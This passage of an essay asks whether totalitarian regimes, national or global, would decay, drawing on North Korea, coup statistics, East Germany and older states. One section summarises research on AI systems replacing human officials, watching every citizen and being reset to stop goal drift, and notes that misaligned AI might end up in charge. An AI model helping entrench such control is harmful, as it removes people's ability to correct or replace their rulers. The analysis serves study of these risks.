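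Caplan takes North Korea as proof that no one invades a nuclear power. In his commentary on Orwell, he says the Kims' weapons let them ignore what the world thinks of their domestic policies, however backward the country becomes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that hermit states eventually become easy to remove. A country with nuclear weapons can fall very far behind before it becomes easy to remove, at least while rivals cannot reliably disable those weapons.

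China's help has mattered as much as nuclear weapons to the North Korean regime's survival, and for longer. China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade and sends back many of the refugees it catches. After Soviet subsidies ended in the early 1990s, a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people. There was no mass revolt, which fits Orwell's view that revolt is not much of a danger, but the country needed foreign food aid to recover. Since 2024 Russia has also supported North Korea, in return for shells and soldiers. Communist Albania was also isolated, but it had broken with both the Soviet Union and China and had no nuclear weapons, and its regime collapsed in 1991 and 1992. Two countries are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that isolation alone did not keep the Kims in power.

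North Korea's borders are as closed as any in the world. *N. Korean defectors revisit heavily-fortified border for fleeting look at home* (Lee, 2026) describes how nearly 100 people who had escaped to the South took a special train to the edge of the heavily mined strip between the two states, because that was the nearest they could get to their home towns. Most people who escape go through China. In 2020 the regime shut that border too, citing Covid, added fences, and told guards to shoot people who approached. Arrivals in the South peaked at 2,914 in 2009, fell to 63 in 2021, and had recovered only to a little over 200 a year by 2025.

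According to The Korea Times' *Number of incarcerated N. Korean defectors rises to 172 in 2025* (2026), 34,538 North Koreans have resettled in the South, or roughly one for every 750 of the North's about 26 million people. Emigration on this scale embarrasses the regime but does not deplete the country's workforce or army.

Some people who get out of North Korea choose to return. In November 2026 seven North Koreans drifted into the Sea of Japan on a fishing boat. After their rescue, six sailed home and one chose the South, as Jooheon Kim reported in *6 rescued North Koreans repatriated by sea* (2026). The six returning doesn't show that they support the regime. The state punishes the relatives of those who defect, so people with families in the North have strong reasons to return whatever they believe.

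Information crosses North Korea's border more easily than people do. Smugglers bring in South Korean films and television series on memory cards, mostly from China. A law of December 2020 allows years of forced labour for watching such material and the death penalty for distributing it. *Prevent stable global totalitarian regimes through uncensorable broadcasts*, a proposal on the same forum as Reistad's draft, calls North Korea "remarkably stable" and names its better-off neighbours, above all the South, as the main source of instability. It relied partly on knowledge some five years old, but the basic description is familiar. Each small group of citizens has an overseer, who also has an overseer, and anyone who fails to report forbidden knowledge may be sent to a camp with their whole family. Near the Chinese border, people can pick up foreign phone networks. Further inland, the regime's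 monopoly on information is probably close to complete.

It is disputed whether the leaks are dangerous to the regime. Caplan suspects that contact with foreigners would not seriously threaten a totalitarian system, and that leaders who forbid it are paranoid. One of his readers answered that the Soviet bloc had sound reasons to fear exposure to the West. The penalties in the 2020 law are evidence that Kim Jong Un takes the danger seriously, but not that he is right to. Either way, his regime has faced the foreign example for decades and has so far contained its influence by terror.

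The North Korean regime's control has not been total. The same forum writer says that grey markets, which run largely on Chinese money and phones, have in effect become the country's real economy. By Linz and Stepan's criteria, a large economy outside the state's plans is a step away from the totalitarian type. The regime tolerated the markets when it could not feed people and has since tried to reverse some of this change. Citing North Korea as 78 years of unbroken totalitarianism therefore slightly overstates the case.

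North Korea fits Caplan's argument least well on succession. He argues that leaders soften because they have seen how much better life is elsewhere. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, yet after taking over at his father's death in 2011 he had his powerful uncle executed within two years and went on to tighten control over foreign culture. He did not have to believe the official doctrine to do this. The heir of such a family has a great deal to lose from reform, quite possibly including his life, and that can remain a reason to resist it however much he has seen of life abroad.

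One of Caplan's readers on Econlib suggested that the most ruthless man usually wins the first struggle for power and then removes everybody nearly as ruthless, so only milder people are left to succeed him. A family dynasty avoids this because the founder can pick and train a brutal son. Another reader pointed out that a ruler's family offers very few candidates and that exceptional traits tend to fade between generations. Caplan mostly agreed with the second reader. He thinks hereditary dictators are the least selected for bloodthirstiness and the most likely to give up power peacefully. Two successions have now gone against that expectation, but both were in one family, and a weak or reform-minded heir could still prove him right.

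So a rich, free neighbour does not bring down a poor totalitarian regime quickly, even when the two peoples speak the same language. We don't yet know whether it does so slowly, because Caplan thought the hermit strategy could work for a few generations, and only the third Kim is in power. People also discuss North Korea because it survived, while most of the Communist governments that existed in 1980 did not. It has never had to keep up with its rivals in general, because it needed only a patron next door and nuclear weapons, an old technology that it acquired 61 years after the United States.

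### If one large country is lost

A regime of this kind would be a far greater catastrophe in a much bigger country. In the scenario 80,000 Hours calls "one country is lost," a totalitarian government in a large country uses AI and other technologies to entrench its rule over its own people indefinitely. If the country were the size of India or China, about a sixth of the world's people would lose their future, though the rest of humanity would not.

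80,000 Hours suspects that control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, simply because authoritarian government is so common. Such a country would also affect people outside it by having a say in matters that concern everyone, such as 80,000 Hours' example of how outer space is governed.

The main objection is that a closed regime falls behind free rivals. Censorship and fear discourage invention, but openness brings back the totalitarian dilemma. North Korea's regime has survived its backwardness because nuclear weapons have stayed effective for eighty years. AI could change that if it let the leading countries find hidden missiles or disable them before launch. A regime that had not kept up might then lose its deterrent.

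One reply, from 80,000 Hours, is that the regime can buy, copy or steal AI instead of inventing it. Dictatorships have a fair record at this when they care enough. Caplan says that Communist regimes made consumer goods badly but often had world-class armed forces, secret police and border guards, because they rewarded those sectors. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, acquired uranium-enrichment technology from a Pakistani smuggling network and now runs some of the world's most successful hacking teams. An AI model is in some ways easier to steal than a bomb, since it is a set of files. But the chips to run it are harder to get in quantity, and a model trained on foreign writing would presumably contain a good deal of information that the regime wanted to keep from its officials.

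Copying also takes time, and the delay matters more the faster the leaders advance. Being three years behind means little if military technology changes slowly, but it could be ruinous during an intelligence explosion, when a three-year lead might be worth as much as several decades used to be. For the one-country view to hold, the regime has to stay close enough to its rivals that attacking it would always do the attacker serious harm. That requires much less than parity, but the requirement rises as the rivals advance.

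The other reply is that a regime that expects to fall behind has a reason to seek wider control early, while it is still strong. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when an American oil embargo was weakening them month by month. This is a sound warning to free countries that they cannot just wait for a closed rival to decay. But it is a weak defence of the claim that one country is enough, because a regime that has to expand to survive was not secure within its borders. The reply also applies only to states that could plausibly win. North Korea could not, and even a great power with a working nuclear deterrent and a quiet population might prefer to stay within its borders and keep copying other countries.

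## The case that even a world regime would decay

A country with nuclear weapons and closed borders can keep foreigners out, but the people best placed to remove its dictator, including some who command his troops, are already inside. If dictatorships mostly fail from within, a dictator who conquered the world would still face his most dangerous enemies, and having no foreign rivals would not save his regime.

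### Who removes dictators

Much of the evidence for this view comes from counts of how dictators lose office. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, looked at the authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote of a ruling body, or handed over to an heir. Of the remaining 316, Svolik could tell how 303 lost power:

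| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

"Coup" here means any forced removal by insiders, military or civilian, so it includes Khrushchev's removal by his party colleagues in 1964. Svolik attributes the pattern to how dictators share power. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies' only real protection against a dictator who wants more power is the threat to replace him.

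Foreign intervention accounts for just 16 cases, but that count can understate the outside world's influence because it records who removed the leader, not why. Insiders removed Mussolini, for example, because he was losing a war. In July 1943, two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily, his own Grand Council voted against him and the king had him arrested.

A count that begins in 1946 also misses the two periods when war ended regimes most often, around the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers both, recording how more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies and colonial governments, ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups of all kinds were the most common ending, as one would expect from Svolik's figures, but wars between states and foreign interventions each ended more regimes than popular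 uprisings did.

Svolik's 68% is also a poor guide to totalitarian rulers. Allies can check most dictators, but a few, whom Svolik calls "established autocrats", gain so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Such rulers usually lose power in some way other than a coup. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Gaddafi. None of the men who led the four standard totalitarian regimes at their height fell to a coup either. Stalin died of a stroke, Mao and Kim Il Sung also died in office, and Hitler killed himself as the Red Army closed in.

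### Leaders fall more often than regimes

When Islamic extremists assassinated President Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, succeeded him and the regime survived. When the Shah of Iran fled in 1979, his regime collapsed and the clerics built a new autocracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish these cases in *New Data Set* by defining a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when those rules change, whether or not the leader does.

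This definition yields 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. A coup can even help a regime survive if it replaces a leader whose mistakes were endangering everyone around him.

The kind of dictatorship affects how much safer the regime is than its leader. In monarchies, about 5% of rulers were ousted each year, but only about 2% of regimes fell. Where officers ruled as a group, 16% to 20% of leaders and 13% of regimes fell each year, so controlling the army did not guarantee that a regime would last. In dictatorships built around one man, the two rates were similar.

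Even the monarchies' rate is far too high for the kind of permanence that people fear. A regime with a constant 2% risk of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years, and its chance of lasting a century is 13%:

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a world regime would need a yearly risk below 0.07%, about a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. The risk need not stay constant, and a world ruler might well reduce it, but the reduction would have to be roughly this large.

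Regimes can also soften without falling, as the Soviet and Chinese regimes did after Stalin and Mao died. This is the better supported of the two arguments that a totalitarian world state would not last.

### How global reach would affect each cause of decay

Plots by insiders would probably be about as common under a world regime as under a national one. The ruler would still depend on generals and police chiefs, and each of them could still hope to replace him. Plotters would have no help from abroad, which favours the ruler, but he would have nowhere to flee. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69% of leaders of one-man dictatorships faced exile, prison or death after losing power. Exile is usually the mildest of these, and without it both the ruler and the plotters would have more reason to kill.

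Global reach would do little about disputed succession, which Caplan considers the key to how long a regime lasts. The evidence on its importance is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. In Djuve and colleagues' data, a leader's natural death is the rarest way for a regime to end. But a succession can weaken a regime years later. Gorbachev's reforms followed from the choice of a new leader, yet a historian would naturally record them as liberalisation from above, a common ending in the same data. Some dictators have tried to delay succession by prolonging their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il Sung, who died at 82, funded longevity research and had transfusions of young Koreans' blood.

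Hidden bad news would be a worse problem for a world ruler than for a national one. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported enormous harvests because it was dangerous to report small ones, and the state took grain from starving villages based on those reports. A national dictator who suspects his officials are lying can read foreign newspapers and trade statistics. A world ruler would have only his own officials' reports. He could set up rival agencies to check on one another, but they would be afraid of him too.

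The lack of competitors would also let mistakes pile up. Legal systems, software and firms seem to deteriorate with age, much as organisms do. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that a world government might "rot" in this way because nothing would force it to perform well.

It is less clear that decay would bring the regime down. Stalin's refusal to believe that Hitler would attack was nearly fatal because the German army could take advantage of it. Mao's party survived the famine it had caused. With no foreign enemy to exploit its mistakes, a world regime could make more of them than a national one and survive most of them. The exception is a failure so large that the regime could no longer feed its soldiers. North Korea got through the famine of the 1990s with food from abroad, but a world regime would have no outside source of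 food.

The greatest danger of global reach to the regime seems to be a split among its regional commanders. A ruler of the whole planet has to trust people far from the capital with armed forces, and fear of a foreign enemy would no longer keep them united. At their peak the Mongols ruled about a fifth of the world's land, and no foreign power threatened their heartland. When the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers went to war over the throne, and the empire broke into four parts. A modern ruler can watch the provinces far more closely than the Mongols could, and without foreign enemies could keep regional forces small. Still, one successful breakaway would bring back foreign competition. Assadi points out that even if a world government lasted a million years before dissolving into rival states, it would have ruled for only a small part of the time that life on Earth has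 left.

Global reach would, however, help the regime considerably in resisting changes in values. Values change partly because people die and their children disagree with them, which would happen under any government run by mortals. But they also change because of competition, which a world government could stop.

Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this for humanity. Assadi calls a future shaped by such competition an "evolutionary future". A world government could prevent it by using its monopoly on force to ban practices that give an advantage but lead to a future its rulers do not want.

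A totalitarian world regime would have no rivals, so it could refuse the markets, foreign training and new means of communication that a national regime may have to accept to keep up with other countries. Its values would then probably drift more slowly, but they would still drift as each generation replaced the last.

### Replacing disloyal officials with AI

Finnveden and colleagues reply that nearly every cause of decay depends on people who plot, die, lie or change their minds, and that AI systems could do those people's jobs. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

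Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or security forces launch them or decline to stop them. If loyal AI systems replaced these forces, rebels would have to defeat the regime militarily. AI could also watch everyone. In 2022, by the paper's estimate, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price was expected to fall. In a rich, highly automated economy, a regime could afford one AI guard for every person. AI officials would also have less reason to falsify harvest reports, because they would have no career or family to protect.

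To stop the AI systems' goals from drifting, the regime could store the original versions and run fresh copies whenever it faced a difficult decision. It could give each copy a different summary of the situation and see whether they agreed. It could also regularly reset working systems to a tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned a lot. An AI could then keep enforcing a founder's wishes long after his death. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution built like this could last for millions of years, though they argue only that it is feasible and mostly don't address how likely it is.

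One of the three assumptions behind their argument is that the AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and the paper treats alignment and the prevention of drift as the less certain part of the case. If alignment failed, people would not necessarily be freed, because according to the paper, misaligned AI would more likely end up in charge.

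The regime also needs redundancy, with copies of its data, AI systems and equipment in so many places that no local disaster or attack could destroy them all. This is a good defence against earthquakes and bombs but a weaker one against hackers, because identical systems tend to have identical flaws. The authors say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here, and that some attacks might do worldwide damage only where power is highly centralised.

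Finally, the regime must face no disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AI-run institutions could pursue their goals "until an external source stops them", and for the longest-lasting cases they assume uncontested military and economic dominance. This makes global reach relevant to the argument again. It also matters for alignment, which they think would be easier for a dominant regime because it could make do with human-level AI, ban anything better and spend as long as it liked inspecting each system. They also suggest that a regime very afraid of drift could halt technological progress and even philosophy.

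A country with serious rivals could not safely do any of this. If it took the time to inspect every system and its rivals did not, they would probably overtake it. That is much like Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, with AI systems in place of future leaders.

World rule is the surest way out of this, but perhaps not the only one. Assadi thinks a society could also ignore its competitors if defence had a strong enough advantage over attack. The Andaman Islanders could remain hunter-gatherers for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If future weapons favoured defence as strongly as the ocean once did, a single country could stagnate safely. Assadi is unsure whether they will.

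The regime also has to survive the transition to automation. Until machines have taken over the essential jobs, it still needs its generals, police chiefs and engineers. They can see that they are about to lose their leverage, which gives them a reason to act early, and some of them will be able to decide whom the new systems obey. A ruler could reduce the risk by automating gradually, but that would give plotters more time.

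### What each side predicts

If dictatorships decay from within whatever their size, a world regime would soften or break up within a few generations, much as national ones have. In that case, AI might delay the decay but would not prevent it, because the few people controlling the AI would still grow old and quarrel. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, however, the danger from insiders should shrink as machines take over the work of soldiers and officials, and almost vanish once the regime needs no human cooperation. After that, only a stronger outside power or a fault in the AI could bring the regime down.

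Autocracies that automate their security forces could provide some evidence long before anyone rules the world. If the first prediction is right, they should keep having coups at about the usual rate. If the second is right, coups should become rare, while defeat in war remains as dangerous to these regimes as ever.

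## What war, emigration and foreign example did to past dictatorships

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's count, but war has ended the most extreme regimes much more often. 80,000 Hours names four that fell to military defeat: Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan, and the Khmer Rouge. Italy and Japan are doubtful examples of totalitarianism. Mussolini's movement made the word famous, but the king and the army kept enough independence to remove him. Japan's wartime government was a shifting alliance of generals, admirals and courtiers, with no all-powerful party.

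### Defeat in war

All four regimes had attacked other countries before anyone invaded them. No country intervened to stop the Khmer Rouge from killing Cambodians, but Vietnam invaded in late December 1978, after Khmer Rouge troops had repeatedly crossed into Vietnam and massacred villagers. The Vietnamese army took the Cambodian capital in about two weeks.

This pattern fits Arendt's warning that totalitarian leaders might provoke the whole world into uniting against them. It fits less well with Caplan's view that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable as a single world government, because dictatorships were also in danger from each other. Communist Vietnam destroyed the Khmer Rouge. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the two largest totalitarian states of the 1940s, fought until the Nazi regime was gone, and Stalin's army did most of the fighting against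 Hitler's.

None of the four defeated regimes had nuclear weapons, and no foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a country that did. That record covers only about ten countries and eighty years, but it supports the view that one well-defended country is enough, at least as far as invasion is concerned.

### Economic competition and the Soviet retreat

Rivals can also wear a regime down without fighting it. In the late 1980s Gorbachev made large concessions on arms control, announced a cut of half a million troops, and let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford to compete, though many scholars credit new ideas among Soviet leaders.

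The CIA estimated, probably too generously, that the Soviet economy peaked in 1970 at 57% of the size of the American one. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took over in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. British leaders had changed their foreign policy in response to a smaller gap, when Britain grew 0.8 points a year more slowly than Germany between 1893 and 1913. The Soviet Union was also spending 15% to 20% of its output on defence, at least four times the American share, and falling behind in the technology that the next generation of weapons would need. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, compared with almost 8.7 million in the United States.

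Brooks and Wohlforth looked at Soviet hard-liners to separate the effect of economic pressure from that of new ideas. These officials saw the same economic figures as Gorbachev but had little sympathy for his thinking, so if ideas had driven the retreat, they should have fought it. They objected to particular concessions, but most accepted that the country had to pull back. Marshal Yazov, the defence minister, joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, but when asked years later whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he answered "Absolutely". Marshal Akhromeyev, who hanged himself when the coup failed, had also concluded that the economy could not support further confrontation.

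The Soviet experience shows that theft alone doesn't close a closed regime's technological gap. The KGB stole Western technology on a large scale, but according to Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, its agents grew frustrated because Soviet industry kept failing to use what they brought home. A stolen AI model might be easier to use, since it arrives in working order.

English (2002) replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth had favoured material causes and neglected the "new thinkers" whom Gorbachev led. *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri's survey of the historical debate, emphasises both Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan as well as economic and social change.

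The timing partly supports Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. Moscow had already ruled out sending troops into Poland in 1980 and 1981, under Brezhnev, and Wohlforth attributes this reluctance to cost. Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that, on Wohlforth's account, new policy ideas began to reach the top leadership in 1982 and 1983, before Gorbachev was in charge. So the Soviet retreat abroad probably didn't depend entirely on Gorbachev.

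Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain only the change in Soviet foreign policy, and their evidence can't show that competition made the domestic reforms necessary. Brezhnev and his two elderly successors worried about decline for years without relaxing censorship or allowing contested elections. Gorbachev did both, and the party lost power as a result. China's leaders faced a far poorer economy in 1978 and opened it to trade while keeping the party's monopoly of power. North Korea's leaders kept it too, but without a comparable opening to trade.

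Brooks and Wohlforth supply evidence that Caplan's argument lacked. In memoir after memoir, they found formerly loyal party officials recalling that knowledge of the country's decline had damaged their morale and made them question their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because people who write memoirs after a collapse tend to remember having had doubts. But it concerns the officials whose loyalty the regime needed.

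The Soviet Union was also unusually sensitive to falling behind. It measured itself against a single richer rival, nearly all the advanced economies were allied against it, and it was subsidising an empire. A totalitarian state that wanted only to be left alone would face much less pressure to keep up.

### When the leading powers change places

Competition between great powers also affects countries outside it. Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, argues that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states, which he calls "hegemonic shocks", produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. The standard examples are the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. In his statistical tests, changes in the leading states' shares of power help explain these waves even after he controls for each country's domestic conditions and its neighbours'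 influence. He gets similar results whether he measures power by GDP or by an index of military and industrial strength.

A rising power can impose its form of government by force, as the Soviet army did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or reward governments that adopt it with trade, loans and protection. Other countries may also copy it unprompted because it seems to work. In the 1930s the democracies were stuck in the Depression while Germany rearmed and returned to full employment, and politicians from Romania to Brazil borrowed from fascism.

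Caplan and Somin mostly treat foreign example as a help to freedom, and since 1945 it often has been. Gunitsky's account in *Aftershocks* suggests that it helps whoever appears to be winning. If a totalitarian state gained a large lead in AI, some governments might copy its institutions long before it had to threaten them. The outside pressures on that state would then weaken even if it conquered no one.

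Such waves do not reach every country. The Soviet collapse brought down Communist governments from Albania to Mongolia, but the parties in China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba kept power. Gunitsky also finds, in a separate paper on why democracy spreads and retreats, that part or all of each wave later reverses. So a lead in power can change many governments quickly without entrenching the new ones.

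### East Germany and the uses of emigration

Berman describes a constant flow of people from East Germany to the West from the state's founding in 1949 until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Well over two and a half million people left in those years, out of a population of about 18 million, and many of them were young and skilled. The government at first tried to compete. Its second five-year plan promised to overtake West Germany by 1961 in consumption per person of important foods and consumer goods, according to a history extracted by the blog Far Outliers (2023). In 1961, the government instead fenced off West Berlin along a line of some 90 miles, completing its existing 857-mile border with West Germany.

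The Wall stopped the loss of workers for 28 years, and the regime became one of the steadiest in the Soviet bloc. This period of East Germany's history supports the view that a dictatorship can deal with emigration by closing its border.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his own theory to explain what happened next. In 1970 he had distinguished two responses to discontent, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and protesting), and had treated them mainly as alternatives. The blog Six Foot Turkey (2021) describes this as a "hydraulic" model, in which exit lets off steam that would otherwise drive protest, so a regime that lets its critics leave should face less protest at home.

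In 1989 emigration from East Germany and protest within it grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left that way or through West German embassies. The exodus showed those who remained how many others were unhappy. Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that it also gave protesters something to rally around. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman that the second slogan also meant "You won't get rid of us", which was probably the more alarming message for the government.

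The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, from 25 September to 18 December. The largest, on 6 November, drew more than 300,000 people. The Wall fell three days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

Emigration was only one of the outside pressures that brought down the East German dictatorship. Soviet tanks had crushed a workers' uprising there in June 1953. In 1989 several hundred thousand Soviet troops were still in the country, but Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. He had also made it clear enough that he would not punish Hungary for opening its border. Soviet economic decline contributed to this retreat, which made the exodus possible, and the exodus set off the protests. Studying each outside pressure separately can hide how much one depends on another.

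East Germany was also about as vulnerable to emigration as a country can be. West Germany was richer, shared its language, and gave every East German citizenship on arrival. Unlike Poland, East Germany had little reason to exist as a separate country if it became democratic. Few dictatorships have such a counterpart. North Korea has one in South Korea, but it has kept its borders shut.

Cuba is the usual example of emigration helping a dictatorship. After the revolution of 1959, Fidel Castro repeatedly let large numbers of discontented people leave for the United States. About 125,000 left from the port of Mariel in 1980. In August 1994, days after a riot in Havana, Castro told the coastguard to stop holding back people on rafts, and some 35,000 set off within weeks. The departures removed people who might have organised an opposition, and the money emigrants later sent home supported the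 economy. The Communist government lasted more than thirty years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its patron, though one can't know how it would have fared if its opponents had stayed.

East Germany used the same method on a small scale. It expelled well-known dissidents and sold political prisoners to West Germany for hard currency. This is one reason its opposition was weaker than Poland's. Emigration seems to help a regime while it controls who leaves and when, but to hurt it once it loses control of its border.

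This complicates the argument that a world dictatorship would be more secure because nobody could leave it. The regime would also have nowhere to send its opponents. It would have to win them over, lock them up or kill them, and would need far more police than Castro did.

### What West German television did to its East German viewers

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that watching West German television made young East Germans more supportive of their government. This runs against Caplan's argument, which depends on contact with freer countries making people lose faith in a totalitarian system. East Germany should have been the clearest example of that effect, because by the 1980s 85% to 90% of its people regularly watched West German television, which was in their own language and carried plenty of political news.

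People who disliked the regime may have been more likely to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have shown the effect of watching. Kern and Hainmueller used geography to avoid this problem. Hills and distance from the transmitters cut off most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, from the signal, so whether people there watched depended largely on where they lived and much less on what they thought of the government.

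The data came from a formerly secret survey by East Germany's own Central Institute for Youth Research. Between November 1988 and February 1989, the institute questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, with an average age of 23. About 97% of those outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, against 30% of those in Dresden. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the difference in support between the two places by the difference in viewing:

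$$\text{effect of watching}=\frac{\text{support elsewhere}-\text{support in Dresden}}{\text{share watching elsewhere}-\text{share watching in Dresden}}$$

This gives the average effect on people who would watch if they had a signal but would not if they lived in Dresden, an estimated 62% of the sample. The estimate is fair only if Dresden did not differ from the other districts in any other way that affected support. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts on 24 social and economic measures and found nothing unusual about Dresden. Its vote for the Communist-led party in 1946, before television, was also close to average. Few people are likely to have moved to get a better signal, since East Germans moved between counties about once every 64 years on average.

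Survey respondents said whether they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany, and agreed with how the state used its power. With controls for age, family background and other factors, watching West German television raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from one to four. Kern and Hainmueller put the increase at 11% to 15%, though it is about 7% to 9% of the average answers on that scale. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference. An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results, as did a comparison using Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception.

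The most likely explanation is entertainment. East Germany offered little to do in the evenings, and people mostly wanted films and light programmes. Watching West German television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller also tested whether news of Western crime and unemployment had put viewers off capitalism, and found only a weak effect that could have been due to chance.

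In 1988, residents of the Dresden district filed 16.4 new applications to emigrate per 1,000 people, more than twice the average for the eight districts. East Berlin, which had excellent television reception, came second with 11.8, so television was not the only influence. But within the Dresden district, the counties without a signal had about twice the application rate of those with at least partial reception.

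In 1961 the East German regime's youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west, but in August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on the private use of satellite dishes. Officials in the town of Weissenberg had reported that after residents put up an illegal dish, they became more positive about the state and withdrew all their applications to leave. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate.

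All this counts against Caplan, and more so against Arendt, who thought that facts leaking in from abroad would endanger a totalitarian regime. A regime might do better to let foreign entertainment in. *Information from Abroad*, an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, also suggests that foreign media can help a regime. Some citizens with pro-Western views thought better of China after reading fairly positive foreign reports about other countries, apparently because they had imagined life abroad to be even better.

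The German result has two limits. People in Dresden could still listen to Western radio and get letters from relatives, so Kern and Hainmueller measured the effect of television on people who already knew a good deal about the West. They also measured approval, which turned out to be a poor predictor of whether the regime would survive. About two-thirds of respondents agreed, at least largely, that the state used its power in ways that matched their own views. Nine months after the survey ended, the Wall was open, and the former ruling party won 16% of the vote in the free election of March 1990. Some respondents may have hidden their views or not known how many others were unhappy.

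Most importantly, the survey covered ordinary young people, while Caplan's dilemma concerns future leaders. The evidence on leaders is anecdotal but tends to support him. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered why Soviet people lived worse. In the spring of 1978, Vice-Premier Gu Mu took a group of senior Chinese officials around Western Europe for five weeks. They came home shocked by how far China had fallen behind and told the Politburo so, about six months before Deng's reforms began. Deng already wanted change, so the trip may have done more to persuade his colleagues than him. Foreign television can give ordinary viewers an evening's escape from a poor country, but these officials were responsible for the poverty and had the power to act on it.

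### Tokugawa Japan and imperial China

A few older states faced little outside pressure for long periods. None was totalitarian, because their rulers lacked the means to control private life and mostly didn't try to remake it. They can still show what happens to a government that has shut out foreigners or outgrown its neighbours.

In the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, banned their subjects from going abroad on pain of death and expelled the Portuguese. After that, the only Europeans allowed to trade were a few Dutchmen on a small island in Nagasaki harbour, although trade with China and Korea continued. The closure nearly ended emigration and kept out most foreign ideas. Tokugawa rule lasted from 1603 to 1868, and rival lords overthrew only the last of its fifteen shoguns.

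In July 1853 four American warships under Matthew Perry entered the bay below the shogun's capital to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not stop them and signed a treaty the next year. Giving way to foreigners ruined its prestige. Two powerful domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western weapons and led the alliance that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. Famine and debt, which had weakened the government before Perry arrived, also contributed to its fall.

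This is very close to Caplan's prediction that a hermit state will fall behind until outsiders can overpower it. But it took over two centuries, far longer than the few generations he allows. For most of that time the outside world changed slowly, and no strong power had much interest in getting in. Closure became dangerous only once foreigners had industrialized and built steamships and better guns.

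Some of the shogunate's methods resembled those of totalitarian police. It held small groups of households responsible for one another's conduct and required people to register with Buddhist temples to prove they were not Christians. But about 260 lords governed their own domains with their own armed followers, and the cities had a lively commercial culture that the shoguns censored but did not direct.

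For long periods imperial China was much larger than any state near it, although the nomads of the northern steppe remained a serious danger. Ko, Koyama and Sng's *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) argues that this danger explains why China was so often united. A severe threat from one direction favoured a single state with a large army, while Europe faced smaller threats from several sides that no single central government could meet. A united China could keep taxes low in peacetime, and its population grew faster than Europe's. When the central government failed, however, the disaster spread across the whole country.

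The historian Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that Europe gained from never being reunited after Rome fell, because its rulers had to compete and an idea that one of them suppressed could survive under another. Ocean exploration is a well-known example. When the Ming court ended its great voyages in the 1430s, nobody else in China could take them over. Columbus, by contrast, failed to get funding in Portugal but found it in Castile.

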